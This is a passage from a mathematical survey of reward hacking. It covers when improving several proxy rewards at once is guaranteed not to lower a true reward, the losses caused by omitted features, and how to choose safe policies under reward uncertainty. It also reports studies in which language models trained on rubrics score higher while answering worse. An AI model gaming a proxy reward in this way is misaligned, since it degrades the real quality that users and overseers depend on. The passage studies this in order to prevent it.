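If c is positive, dividing by c expresses R with a positive weight on Pᵢ. If c is zero, the right side is zero on V, and adding it to any earlier expression for R gives Pᵢ a positive weight. Doing this for each proxy and averaging the n results makes every weight positive.

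With n = 1, the theorem reduces to R = λP. If λ is positive, the two rewards are equivalent, and if λ is zero, R is trivial. The proviso excludes a trivial P, which admits no improvements. These are the three cases that Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues allows.

### Harsanyi's theorem

This result descends from a theorem about societies that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem assumes that each individual, and society as a whole, ranks lotteries by expected utility. If society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, then social utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant. Many economists read this as an argument for utilitarianism. In the designer's problem, proxies replace individuals, R replaces social utility, and policies replace lotteries. Harsanyi derived the sum from a Pareto condition, but the designer works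 in the opposite direction, checking whether R is such a sum to learn whether the Pareto rule is safe.

Indifference alone leaves the signs of the weights open. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) keeps this weaker condition on purpose, because if everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, society may want the opposite of what the sociopath wants. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, settled how the signs depend on the condition. Their theorem covers any functions f₀, f₁, …, fₙ on any set, as long as the vectors (f₀(x), …, fₙ(x)) fill a convex region:

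| Condition on f₀ | Weights in f₀ = λ₁f₁ + … + λₙfₙ + constant |
|---|---|
| It is level whenever all the others are level | any sign |
| It does not fall when none of the others falls | zero or more |
| It also rises when, in addition, at least one of the others rises | all greater than zero |

A condition that applies only to changes that strictly improve every proxy must also assume that such a change exists. If f₁ = y and f₂ = −y, no change raises both, so f₀ = x meets every such condition even though it is not a combination of f₁ and f₂.

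For policies, the vector is (R·η, P₁·η, …, Pₙ·η), and its values form a convex region because Ω is convex and the vector is linear in η. The theorem therefore also holds for any convex part of Ω, such as a face or the set of policies that use up a budget exactly, as long as we count only the directions within that part.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, explain why Harsanyi's own assumptions do not cover reinforcement learning. His theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and includes every probability distribution over them, but an agent can have infinitely many possible histories, and its policies produce only some of the distributions over those histories. Skalse and Abate instead use visit counts to prove that if a rule for trading off several rewards ranks policies as some single reward would, then a weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking.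 For example, ranking policies by their lowest proxy value has no single-reward equivalent unless one proxy is the lowest for every policy. The proof cites a lemma that the set of all visit-count vectors, Ω, is open within the smallest flat space containing it. This is wrong as printed because Ω is closed, but the proof only needs Ω to have one interior point in that space.

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* points out. For the designer, this means computing all the proxies from the same visit counts, rather than one in a simulator and another on the real robot.

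### Why convexity matters

A convex set of policies contains every point between two of its members, so any difference between two visit-count vectors can be scaled down, and averages of these differences are also differences between policies in the set. Two policies in the set can therefore differ along any direction in the span of these differences, if the step is short enough. When R is not a non-negative combination of the proxies, Farkas's lemma gives a direction that lowers R without lowering any proxy, and a convex set always contains two policies that differ along it.

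A finite set of policies may not contain a Pareto improvement that lowers true value, even when the true reward R is not a combination of the proxies. For example, suppose the robot has its eight deterministic policies, R is (1, 1, 1), and the two proxies are (1, 0, 0), which scores only the attic, and (0, 1, 0), which scores only the bedroom. R is not a combination of these proxies, and each is hackable on its own. The Pareto rule is still safe on these eight policies, because every Pareto improvement also raises the sum of the proxies, (1, 1, 0), which is unhackable there. If the robot can randomise, however, moving from (0, 0, 1) to (0.1, 0, 0) is a Pareto improvement that lowers true value from 1 to 0.1.

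Even on the eight policies, the rule protects the kitchen only if it rejects changes that leave both proxies the same. A learner that also accepts these changes can go from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 0) and stop cleaning altogether.

### Two proxies fail in the cube and three succeed

Now suppose two supervisors each score two rooms, so that the proxies are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Together they cover every room, but their combinations have the form (a, a + b, b), which cannot equal (1, 1, 1) because both proxies count the bedroom. Because of this double counting, a step of (−1, 1.1, −1) raises each proxy by 0.1 but lowers true value by 0.9. The full step doesn't fit inside the cube, but nine tenths of it does, from (0.9, 0, 0.9) to (0, 0.99, 0). Both proxies then rise from 0.9 to 0.99 while true value falls from 1.8 to 0.99.

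Adding a third supervisor, who scores the attic and the kitchen, fixes this. The three proxies (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) add up to (2, 2, 2), so R is half their sum. The true gain from any change is therefore half the total gain on the proxies, and every Pareto improvement on the proxies increases R.

The designer doesn't need to know that the weights are one half each, because the Pareto rule with these three proxies is safe for every true reward that is a non-negative combination of them. These are the rewards that satisfy the triangle inequalities from the finite case. However, the rule rejects more changes. The next table adds proxies step by step. Its last two columns count all directions in the cube's three-dimensional space equally (derived here).

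| Proxies in use | True rewards for which the rule is safe | Share of all true rewards | Share of all directions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | multiples of (1, 1, 0) | 0% | 50% |
| add (0, 1, 1) | those of the form (a, a + b, b) | 0% | 33% |
| add (1, 0, 1) | no room worth more than the other two together | 4.4% | 25% |
| add (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | no room has negative value | 12.5% | 12.5% |
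| add (0, 0, −1) | the kitchen may have any value | 25% | 0% (only changes that leave the kitchen alone) |
| add (−1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0) | all | 100% | none |

The trade-off is unavoidable, because the accepted directions form the dual cone of the proxies, and widening a cone narrows its dual. The three single-room proxies and (−1, −1, −1) are enough to reach the last row. Any change that cleans every room at least as often, and at least one room more often, raises the total, which (−1, −1, −1) forbids. In general, m + 1 well-chosen proxies rule out every change in an m-dimensional direction space.

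The zeros at the top of the third column matter more in practice. With fewer than m proxies, the rewards they cover form a lower-dimensional slice of V, and almost any small error in R moves it off that slice. When V has hundreds of dimensions, a designer with a few dozen proxies gets an exact guarantee only if the true reward is built from exactly those proxies.

### Omitted features

The main objection to the Pareto rule is that the true reward may include a feature that no proxy measures, such as whether the robot breaks a vase. If the vase's reward is not a combination of the proxies on V, some direction makes the robot break the vase more often without changing any proxy's value. Adding a small Pareto improvement to that direction gives a change that the rule accepts but that lowers true value. More proxies don't help if none of them measures the vase.

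Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, gave an early formal account of how much harm such an omission can do. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, and the person's utility is continuous and strictly increasing in each. A resource constraint, also strictly increasing in each attribute, limits which combinations are feasible, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The robot's proxy is a strictly increasing function of only J < L of the attributes. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually raises the proxy to its highest possible value, or without bound if the proxy has no upper limit.

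Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. The proof also covers a robot that follows the Pareto rule on the J attributes and stops only when no Pareto improvement remains (derived here), because this trade raises one attribute in the proxy and lowers none of the others.

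The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. The condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every level of utility, however low, optimisation eventually brings utility to that level or below, provided an omitted attribute has enough room to fall.

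Their example is a content recommender whose designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally, but put only the first two in the proxy. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. As the system optimises the proxy, total utility rises and then falls. The best feasible state has all four attributes at 5, for a total utility of 20. The proxy is highest with the first two at about 7.1 and the others at 0, for a total utility of about 14.1 (derived here).

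The loss in this example is modest because the constraint keeps every attribute within fixed limits. Losses are also limited in a finite environment, where Ω is bounded and so is the value of any omitted feature. The theorem about unlimited losses therefore does not apply to the setting of Skalse and colleagues, but the argument about where the resources come from still does.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined remedies. If the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, a gain in a suitable proxy is an equal gain in utility. In terms of cones, this means adding both the omitted feature and its negative to the list of proxies, as the table does with the kitchen, so the designer has to know what to add. If the robot may move in any way that raises the proxy, it might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The best guarantee the designer can then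 get is zero gain in utility, by switching the robot off immediately.

A better guarantee holds for a robot that wastes nothing, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as far as its gains on the proxy require. The designer ranks the attributes by how much utility each adds per unit of resources and includes the top J in the proxy. Near the starting state, any increase in the proxy then also increases utility. Once the ranking changes, the designer has to update the proxy.

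Wang and Huang (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, which models an agent that divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which the designer evaluates. The agent puts less effort into every unevaluated dimension than the ideal allocation would. They add that an agent's tools interact in pairs, so the number of dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools, and the evaluated share shrinks towards zero unless evaluation grows as fast. Because the result compares the agent's allocation with the ideal one, it does not show that training makes the agent worse than it was at the start.

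Language models can score better on a list of criteria and still be judged worse overall. Developers often train models on such lists, called rubrics, which a second model checks one criterion at a time. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions with an accurate checker, then had three stronger models compare its answers with those of the untrained model. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about one point, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding.

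These rubrics add up their criteria, so the losses could come from omitted features or from gains on one criterion offsetting losses on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) partly separates the two causes. Training on a summed medical rubric raised a model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the same rubric criteria, so that each group counted only if the answer met all of it, recovered about a third of the loss. The paper's full method, which also voids a group under specified conditions, such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model. The remaining gap fits the theory, since a joint requirement affects only the features its criteria cover. But the group scores are still summed, so compensation between groups may explain part of the gap.

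### When R is almost a combination of the proxies

An exact combination is a lot to ask, and a designer may tolerate small losses. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that Harsanyi's theorem degrades gradually. Applied to policies, his result makes two statements equivalent for any ε ≥ 0:

- No change of policy that lowers none of the proxies lowers true value by more than ε.
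- For some weights λᵢ ≥ 0 and some constant b, the true value of every policy is within ε/2 of λ₁P₁·η + … + λₙPₙ·η + b.

The second statement implies the first because an error that always lies between −ε/2 and ε/2 can change by at most ε between two policies. The converse is harder, and Nascimento proves it with a minimax theorem. Because Ω is closed and bounded, he also shows that the worst possible loss is exactly twice the distance from R to the nearest such combination.

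In the cube with the two proxies (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), adding half of each gives (0.5, 1, 0.5). This falls short of true value by half the attic plus half the kitchen, an error that ranges from 0 to 1 over the cube. The worst loss is therefore at most 1. Moving from (1, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 0) reaches that bound, since it keeps both proxies at 1 and lowers true value from 2 to 1. The worst loss with only the first proxy is also 1, so the second supervisor rejects many harmful changes but does not reduce the worst loss. The third reduces it to zero (derived here).

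The bound does not grow with the length of training. If no accepted step lowers any proxy, the last policy scores at least as well as the first on every proxy, so ε limits the total loss and not just the loss per step. For example, if R is a combination of the proxies plus a reward for keeping a vase intact, the Pareto rule can never lower R by more than the reward for the vase. The bound gives little protection when the omitted feature accounts for most of the true value.

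A designer can also remove the remaining loss by requiring each proxy i to rise by at least a margin εᵢ. Nascimento shows that if this rule never lowers true value, R differs from some combination of the proxies, with non-negative weights λᵢ, by an error whose range is at most λ₁ε₁ + … + λₙεₙ. The designer needs the converse, which holds because an error within this bound cannot cancel the required gains. With the two supervisors, a margin of 0.5 each is enough. Their proxies add up to (1, 2, 1), which overstates the true reward only by counting the bedroom twice. If both proxies rise by 0.5, their sum rises by at least 1, and the extra count of the bedroom accounts for at most 1 of that, so true value cannot fall (derived here). However, the learner has to find large improvements and cannot proceed by small steps.

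### When each proxy is itself uncertain

A designer may be unsure about the proxies too. For example, several reward models trained on the same feedback may give different estimates of what one supervisor wants. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends Harsanyi's theorem to individuals who each have a convex set of utility functions and prefer one lottery to another only if every function in the set ranks them that way. Society may also have such a set.

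For policies, the corresponding rule accepts a change only if it lowers no version of any proxy. The theorem implies that this rule is safe for R exactly when one version can be chosen from each set so that R is a non-negative combination of the chosen versions. If the designer has a set of candidate true rewards, each must pass this test, but different candidates may use different versions and weights.

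Suppose one supervisor cares about the attic and one other room, and the designer does not know which. The possible versions of this supervisor's proxy then range from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1). A second supervisor's proxy is known to be (0, 1, 1). The midpoint of the first range is (1, 0.5, 0.5), and adding half of the second proxy gives (1, 1, 1), so the rule is safe. Uncertainty about a proxy thus widens the range of true rewards that the rule covers, but it also makes the rule reject more changes, as in the table.

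The proof uses dual cones. The accepted directions form the intersection of the supervisors' cones, and the dual of this intersection is the sum of their dual cones, together with any limits of that sum. Because of these limits, the theorem requires the sum to be closed. Danan and colleagues give an example with a disc of utility functions in which society's utility is a limit of weighted sums but not itself a weighted sum. The condition holds whenever each set has finitely many corners, as it does for a finite collection of reward models and their averages. Even if the condition failed, the Pareto rule would remain safe, because a change that lowers none of the weighted sums cannot lower their limit.

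## Finding safe improvements when the true reward is uncertain

A designer who cannot write down the true reward can often say which of two behaviours is better. If the designer judges a policy with visit counts η′ to be at least as good as one with counts η, then R·(η′ − η) ≥ 0, which is a linear inequality on R. Judgements with differences d₁, …, d_q confine R to a cone:

K = {R : R·d₁ ≥ 0, …, R·d_q ≥ 0}

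Every reward in K is a candidate for the true reward, so a direction d is safe when R·d ≥ 0 for every R in K. The safe directions form the dual cone of K within V. By Farkas's lemma, they are exactly the non-negative combinations of d₁, …, d_q, the directions the designer has already judged to be improvements (derived here).

The designer may instead start with a list of candidate rewards R₁, …, Rₙ and let K be all their non-negative combinations. A direction is then safe exactly when it lowers none of the candidates, which is the previous section's Pareto rule with candidates in place of proxies. The Weyl–Minkowski theorem, which Weuste and Stiglmayr use, guarantees that any cone built from a finite list of rewards, called its generators, can also be defined by finitely many linear inequalities, and vice versa. Converting between the two forms can require a lot of computation, because a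 modest number of inequalities can produce an enormous number of generators.

For the cleaning robot, suppose the designer judges that cleaning any two rooms is at least as good as cleaning only the third. The three differences are (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1), and K is the cone with generators (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The direction (1, 1, −1) changes value under these generators by 2, 0 and 0, so it is safe. The direction (1, 0, −1) changes value by 1, 0 and −1, so it is unsafe, because the attic might be worthless and the kitchen valuable.

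Three judgements help a lot in the cube, but in a direction space of 300 dimensions, they leave a set of safe directions with at most three dimensions. A list of three candidates, by contrast, makes many directions safe but, like a short list of proxies, rarely covers the true reward.

### A proxy from inside the cone

Training still needs a single reward to improve, and a natural choice is some P in K. No safe direction lowers P, but whether every non-zero safe direction raises P depends on where P lies in K.

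If P is in the interior of K (within V) and d is a non-zero safe direction, then P − εd is still in K for a small enough ε > 0. Since d does not lower value under any candidate in K, (P − εd)·d ≥ 0, so P·d ≥ ε|d|² > 0. If P is on the boundary, a flat surface through the origin touches K at P, and moving along the safe direction perpendicular to that surface does not change value under P. For example, moving along the safe direction (1, −1, 1) does not change value under the boundary proxy (1, 1, 0), while value under (1, 0, 1) rises by 2. Value under the interior proxy (1, 1, 1) rises by 1 along that direction.

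A cone with few generators has no interior in V, because some directions leave every candidate reward unchanged. Luan (2017), in *Efficient Solutions in Generalized Linear Vector Optimization*, covers this case with the relative interior, the set of combinations that give every generator a positive weight. He proves that these combinations are exactly the rewards that rise along every safe direction that raises at least one candidate. A designer can therefore get a suitable proxy by adding up the generators.

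A rise in P does not show that a change is safe. The direction (2, 0, −1) raises the proxy (1, 1, 1) by 1 but lowers (0, 1, 1) by 1. In the cube, half of all directions raise this proxy but only a quarter are safe, so half of the directions that raise it are unsafe. Every proxy has this problem unless K is a single ray, because the direction P/|P| − R/|R| from the proof of Theorem 1 raises P and lowers R for any candidate R that is not a multiple of P. An interior proxy can guide the search for improvements, but accepting a change requires a separate test.

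### Two linear programmes

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) defines dominance between policies when the agent is unsure of the transition probabilities. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every candidate set of probabilities, and strictly dominates it if it also does better under at least one. The same definition applies to candidate reward functions when the agent is unsure of the reward.

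With a list of generators, testing dominance takes n inner products. With a list of judgements, it takes a linear programme:

minimise R·(η′ − η) over R in K, with every entry of R between −1 and 1

R is bounded because K contains every positive multiple of each candidate, so the minimum could otherwise be minus infinity. A minimum of zero means that η′ dominates η. If the minimum is negative, the minimising R is a candidate reward that the change would lower, and the designer can inspect it and perhaps rule it out. Maximising the same expression shows whether the dominance is strict.

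A second programme looks for a better policy than the present one, η₀. Take P = R₁ + … + Rₙ and

maximise P·η over η in Ω, subject to Rᵢ·η ≥ Rᵢ·η₀ for every i

By Luan's result, any policy that strictly dominates η₀ satisfies the constraints and has a higher proxy value than η₀. If the maximum proxy value under the constraints equals P·η₀, no such policy exists. If the maximum is higher, the solution strictly dominates η₀, and no policy strictly dominates the solution, because that policy would also satisfy the constraints and have an even higher proxy value (derived here). When K comes from judgements, the designer can write η as η₀ + μ₁d₁ + … + μ_q d_q and search over the weights μⱼ ≥ 0, using any P in the relative interior of K.

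Suppose the robot's three cleaning probabilities can add up to at most 1, and it now cleans the attic with probability 0.8 and never cleans the other two rooms. The programme maximises the total x₁ + x₂ + x₃ without lowering the sum for any pair of rooms. Several policies reach the highest possible total of 1, including (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Both strictly dominate (0.8, 0, 0), and neither dominates the other.

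### When safe improvement runs out

The search ends at a non-dominated policy, one that no allowed policy strictly dominates. Luan proves that when K has flat sides, a policy is non-dominated exactly when it is optimal for some reward in the relative interior of K. This extends work on the geometry of such policies that Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell began in 1953. Luan's result also covers cones of safe directions that contain both a direction and its opposite, which happens whenever there are few candidates. *Benson type algorithms for linear vector optimization and applications* (2013) also treats general flat-sided cones but assumes they contain no such pair.

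Half of the theorem is immediate. A strict improvement on a policy raises every reward in the relative interior, so a policy that is optimal for one of them has no strict improvement. For the other half, Luan separates two cones with a flat surface, but the search programme gives a shorter argument (derived here). If η₀ is non-dominated, it solves its own search programme. The duality theory of linear programming then supplies a price λᵢ ≥ 0 for each constraint, such that η₀ maximises

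P + λ₁R₁ + … + λₙRₙ

over the whole of Ω, with the constraints removed. Since P is the sum of the generators, each generator has a weight of at least 1 in this reward, which therefore lies in the relative interior.

A policy that is optimal for a boundary reward can still be strictly dominated. For example, with no limit on total cleaning, the policy (1, 1, 0) is optimal for the reward (1, 1, 0), but cleaning everything strictly dominates it.

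The theorem implies that if a designer has already trained a policy to the optimum of a reasonable guess at R, and the guess lies in the relative interior of K, no safe improvement is left. Safe improvements exist only for policies that are suboptimal under every reward in the relative interior of K. When the robot can clean at most one room's worth in total, the non-dominated policies are exactly those that use the whole allowance. Moving effort from one room to another then always lowers value under some candidate reward.

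The non-dominated policies form a connected set, and Luan shows that a path of straight segments within it joins any two of them. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, show that for agents that minimise several long-run average costs, the corners of the set are deterministic policies, and neighbouring corners differ in the action they take in exactly one state. A designer can therefore move between non-dominated policies by changing the action in one state at a time. But any step that changes the value under some candidate must lower it under at least one.

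### Choosing among non-dominated policies

Choosing between non-dominated policies requires another criterion. The most cautious is maximin, which picks the policy whose lowest value across the candidate rewards is highest. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that this policy can be found with a linear programme over visit counts when the set of rewards is a finite list or a polytope. The best policy may have to randomise. For example, if one of two actions earns 1 and the other 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which, the maximin policy chooses each with equal probability.

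Maximin has a serious defect when rewards are uncertain, because potential shaping can change its answer (derived here). Suppose the robot can clean at most one room's worth and the candidate rewards are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and their averages. Maximin divides the effort equally. Now add 1 to every policy's value under (1, 1, 0), which leaves that candidate's ranking of policies unchanged. The candidate now never gives a lower value than the others, so it no longer affects the maximin choice. Maximin then puts all the effort into the kitchen, which is worthless under (1, 1, 0).

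Regret avoids this problem because it is a difference between two values under the same reward. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) defines a policy's regret under a reward as the best value any policy achieves under that reward minus the policy's own value. A policy's maximum regret is its largest regret over all candidate rewards, and the *minimax regret* policy minimizes this maximum. If that policy's maximum regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever candidate is the true reward.

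Regret still depends on how each candidate reward is scaled. K contains every multiple of each candidate, so regret over the whole cone is usually unbounded, and the designer must first fix the size of each reward. In the example, replacing (1, 1, 0) with (2, 2, 0) moves the minimax regret policy from equal thirds to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Judgements about which policy is better do not determine these sizes, so the designer must also specify how much is at stake under each candidate.

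A minimax regret policy can also be worse than the present one. To rule this out, the designer can minimise the maximum regret subject to the constraints Rᵢ·η ≥ Rᵢ·η₀ from the search programme. The table compares the results for a robot that starts at (0.8, 0, 0), with the candidates at their original sizes (derived here). The best possible value is 1 under each of the three generators.

| Policy | Value under (1, 1, 0) | Value under (1, 0, 1) | Value under (0, 1, 1) | Maximum regret |
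|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present policy (0.8, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Attic only (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimax regret (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Minimax regret among safe changes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Equal thirds has the lowest maximum regret, but switching to it could reduce true value from 0.8 to 0.67. The safe alternative cannot reduce true value, though its maximum regret is higher, at 0.6.

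Several policies can tie under a worst-case criterion, and some of them may be dominated. In an example from Abate and colleagues, an agent chooses between two actions that may lead to a rewarding state. The first succeeds with an unknown probability, and the second is twice as likely to succeed. Because the unknown probability might be zero, every policy has the same worst-case value, but always taking the second action strictly dominates every other policy. They prove that some policy is always both worst-case optimal and non-dominated when the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in other states. When the reward is uncertain, running the search programme from a minimax regret policy gives a non-dominated policy with no more regret than the starting policy under any candidate reward (derived here).

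A designer may prefer to choose from a short list themselves. Weuste and Stiglmayr study how to represent a large non-dominated set with a few points, so that every point in the set is close to a chosen one and the chosen points are not too close to one another. They point out that the usual conversion to Pareto form distorts distances, and they propose measuring distance with the sides of the cone instead. Under this measure, two policies would be close when every generator, scaled to length one, gives them similar values, however different their behaviour looks (derived here).

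### Computing minimax regret

For a short list of generators of fixed size, minimax regret is easy to compute. For a fixed policy, regret is a convex function of the reward, so it is largest at a corner of the candidate set. The designer finds the best value vᵢ under each generator Rᵢ, then solves a single linear programme that minimises δ over the policies with Rᵢ·η ≥ vᵢ − δ for every i.

The difficulty arises when the designer describes the candidate set by inequalities. For example, separate upper and lower bounds on 50 reward entries define a box with 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) corners. Oh and Kim (2011), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, cite a 2009 proof by Huan Xu and Shie Mannor that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

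Regan and Boutilier avoid listing the corners by generating constraints as needed. A linear programme finds the best policy against a small set of candidate rewards. A second programme then finds the reward under which that policy has the most regret, and adds it to the set. The two alternate until the second finds no reward that gives the policy more regret than those already in the set. The second step is slow because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, and exact computation was feasible only for small environments. Letting those variables take fractional values made the step much faster, and the average error in minimax regret was well under 10% in their tests.

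Another approach first enumerates the policies that could be optimal. Oh and Kim call a policy non-dominated if it is the unique optimum for some candidate reward. This is narrower than the definition used here, under which equal thirds is non-dominated even though it is never a unique optimum. The policies that meet Oh and Kim's definition divide the set of candidate rewards into flat-sided regions, one for each policy. The algorithm starts in one region, computes its sides, steps across each side into the neighbouring region, solves for the optimal policy there, and continues until it finds no new regions.

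The running time grows linearly with the number of policies found, whereas an earlier algorithm by Regan and Boutilier slowed down more sharply as its list grew. But the number of policies can be as high as |A|^|S|. In Oh and Kim's random environments with 5 actions, the average number rose from about 30 with 16 states and two reward parameters to about 10,700 with 64 states and four parameters. On the larger environments, an approximate version came within 5% of the minimax regret in 26 seconds, compared with 243 seconds for the earlier algorithm. The hardware and solvers are long out of date, which affects the timings but not the growth in the number of policies.

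Minimising the largest regret over even a short list of candidate rewards is hard if the policy must be deterministic. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves NP-hardness for deterministic policies over a finite list of environments that may differ in both transitions and rewards. The problem is NP-hard even with two candidate rewards in a single environment (derived here). Suppose an agent visits many rooms equally often, whatever it does. In room i, one action is worth cᵢ under the first candidate and nothing under the second, and the other action is worth cᵢ under the second and nothing under the first. A deterministic policy splits the rooms into two groups, and its regret under each candidate is proportional to the total worth of one group. Minimising the larger regret therefore means splitting a list of numbers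 as evenly as possible, which is a standard NP-hard problem. If the agent can randomise, it can minimise the larger regret by flipping a fair coin in every room.

### Asking further questions

Each further judgement can shrink K and widen the set of safe directions, so a designer at a non-dominated policy can make safe improvement possible again by answering a question. The most direct question is about the change the designer is considering. Suppose the robot divides its whole allowance equally, and the designer considers moving effort from the kitchen to the attic. If the designer judges the attic to be worth at least as much as the kitchen, (1, 0, −1) becomes safe. If the designer judges it to be worth no more, (−1, 0, 1) becomes safe. Either answer gives the robot a safe direction here, but at a corner of Ω the opposite direction may be unavailable.

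Regan and Boutilier tested a systematic version of this with simulated answers. Each question asks whether the reward for one state-action pair is at least b, the midpoint of its current bounds. One strategy selects the pair with the widest bounds. The other multiplies the width by how often the minimax regret policy, or the best policy under its worst-case reward, visits the pair. This avoids questions about rewards that hardly affect the choice of policy.

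In 20 random environments with 50 unknown rewards each, the second strategy reduced maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. It found near-optimal policies after fewer than 50, but needed the remaining questions to prove that they were good. At the end, the bounds still had 68% of their original total width, compared with 16% under the widest-bounds strategy, but the remaining uncertainty no longer affected the decision. In a task with 900 state-action pairs, which involved allocating computing resources between two servers, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions covering 12% of the pairs.

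Questions based on maximin policies did much worse, and a result of Grand-Clément's suggests why. For a convex, closed and bounded set of rewards, the maximin value is the same whether the policy or the worst-case reward is chosen first. If the reward is chosen first, the designer knows it when choosing the policy. So even learning the true reward exactly does not improve the maximin guarantee, though it reduces regret to zero (derived here).

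The wording of the questions matters too. Because of potential shaping, a person who answers questions about single entries of R has to keep one version of the reward in mind throughout. Comparing whole policies avoids this, but Regan and Boutilier note that it is mentally demanding and suggest summarizing policies by how often relevant events occur.

The designer can use demonstrations instead of answers. If the designer assumes that a demonstrator with visit counts η_E is optimal, then R·(η_E − η) ≥ 0 for the visit counts η of every policy. The safe directions are then the non-negative combinations of the differences η_E − η, and the demonstrator dominates every policy (derived here). Copying the demonstrator is therefore safe, but the designer can never use this assumption to certify an improvement on the demonstrator.

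Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relax the assumption. They keep every reward under which the demonstrator performs within a chosen margin of the optimum, and train a policy to minimise its maximum regret over that set. In maze tasks, adding this step to an existing imitation method produced good policies with less training, even from a single demonstration. Their proof that the learned policy is acceptable assumes, among other things, that the set contains a reward that ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. They leave the choice of margin to trial and error.

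If an answer will arrive only shortly before deployment, the designer can prepare several policies and choose between them then. Lutz and colleagues found that regret fell most on every benchmark when they went from one prepared policy to two, often to nearly zero. With the cleaning allowance, an attic-only policy is optimal under two of the three generators and a bedroom-only policy is optimal under the third, so two policies are enough if R is known to be one of the three.

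All of these guarantees depend on correct judgements. A single wrong one can exclude the true reward from K, and changes that lower true value may then pass the dominance test. Contradictory judgements are also dangerous. If the designer ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, the only rewards left in K give all three the same value, so moves between them in any direction pass the test. Before relying on K, the designer should use one more linear programme to check that it contains a reward under which every change judged to be a strict improvement raises value by a positive margin.

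## Keeping training within the safe directions

A designer with a single proxy and no list of judgements may still believe that the proxy points in roughly the right direction. Karwowski and colleagues turned this belief into a rule for when to stop training. They assume that the angle between P and R, which again denote the parts of the proxy and true rewards that lie in V, is at most some known θ. The candidate true rewards therefore fill a round cone around P instead of the flat-sided cones of the previous section.

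### Why true value rises and then falls

Suppose a learner starts in the interior of Ω and always moves in the direction that raises proxy value fastest, a method called steepest ascent. At first that direction is P. If the angle between P and R is less than 90 degrees, R·P is positive, so true value rises along with proxy value.

Eventually the path reaches a face of Ω, where the probability of some action has fallen to zero. The learner can't keep following P without leaving Ω, so it takes the steepest direction that stays inside, which may lower R. This direction is the projection of P onto the cone of directions that stay inside Ω, a result that *A dynamic gradient approach to Pareto optimization with nonsmooth convex objective functions* (2014) extends to several objectives.

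For example, suppose a robot can clean two rooms and its policies fill the unit square. The true reward is (3, −1) because cleaning the second room does slight damage, and the proxy is (3, 2). The robot starts by cleaning each room half the time.

| Stretch of the path | Proxy value | True value | Proxy gain per unit of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.83) | 2.5 to 4.67 | 1 to 2.17 | 3.61 |
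| (1, 0.83) to (1, 1) | 4.67 to 5 | 2.17 to 2 | 2 |

At first, the gains from cleaning the first room outweigh the damage from cleaning the second. Once the robot always cleans the first room, it can raise the proxy only by cleaning the second room more often, which lowers true value.

Whether a bend can reduce true value depends on θ, the angle between P and R, and φ, the angle between P and the outward perpendicular of the face. The path along the face makes an angle of 90° − φ with P, so it makes an angle of at most 90° − φ + θ with R. True value can therefore fall only if θ is greater than φ. The square meets this condition, with φ at 33.7° and θ at 52.1°. The most dangerous faces are those nearly perpendicular to P, because φ is small and the path has to turn sharply there.

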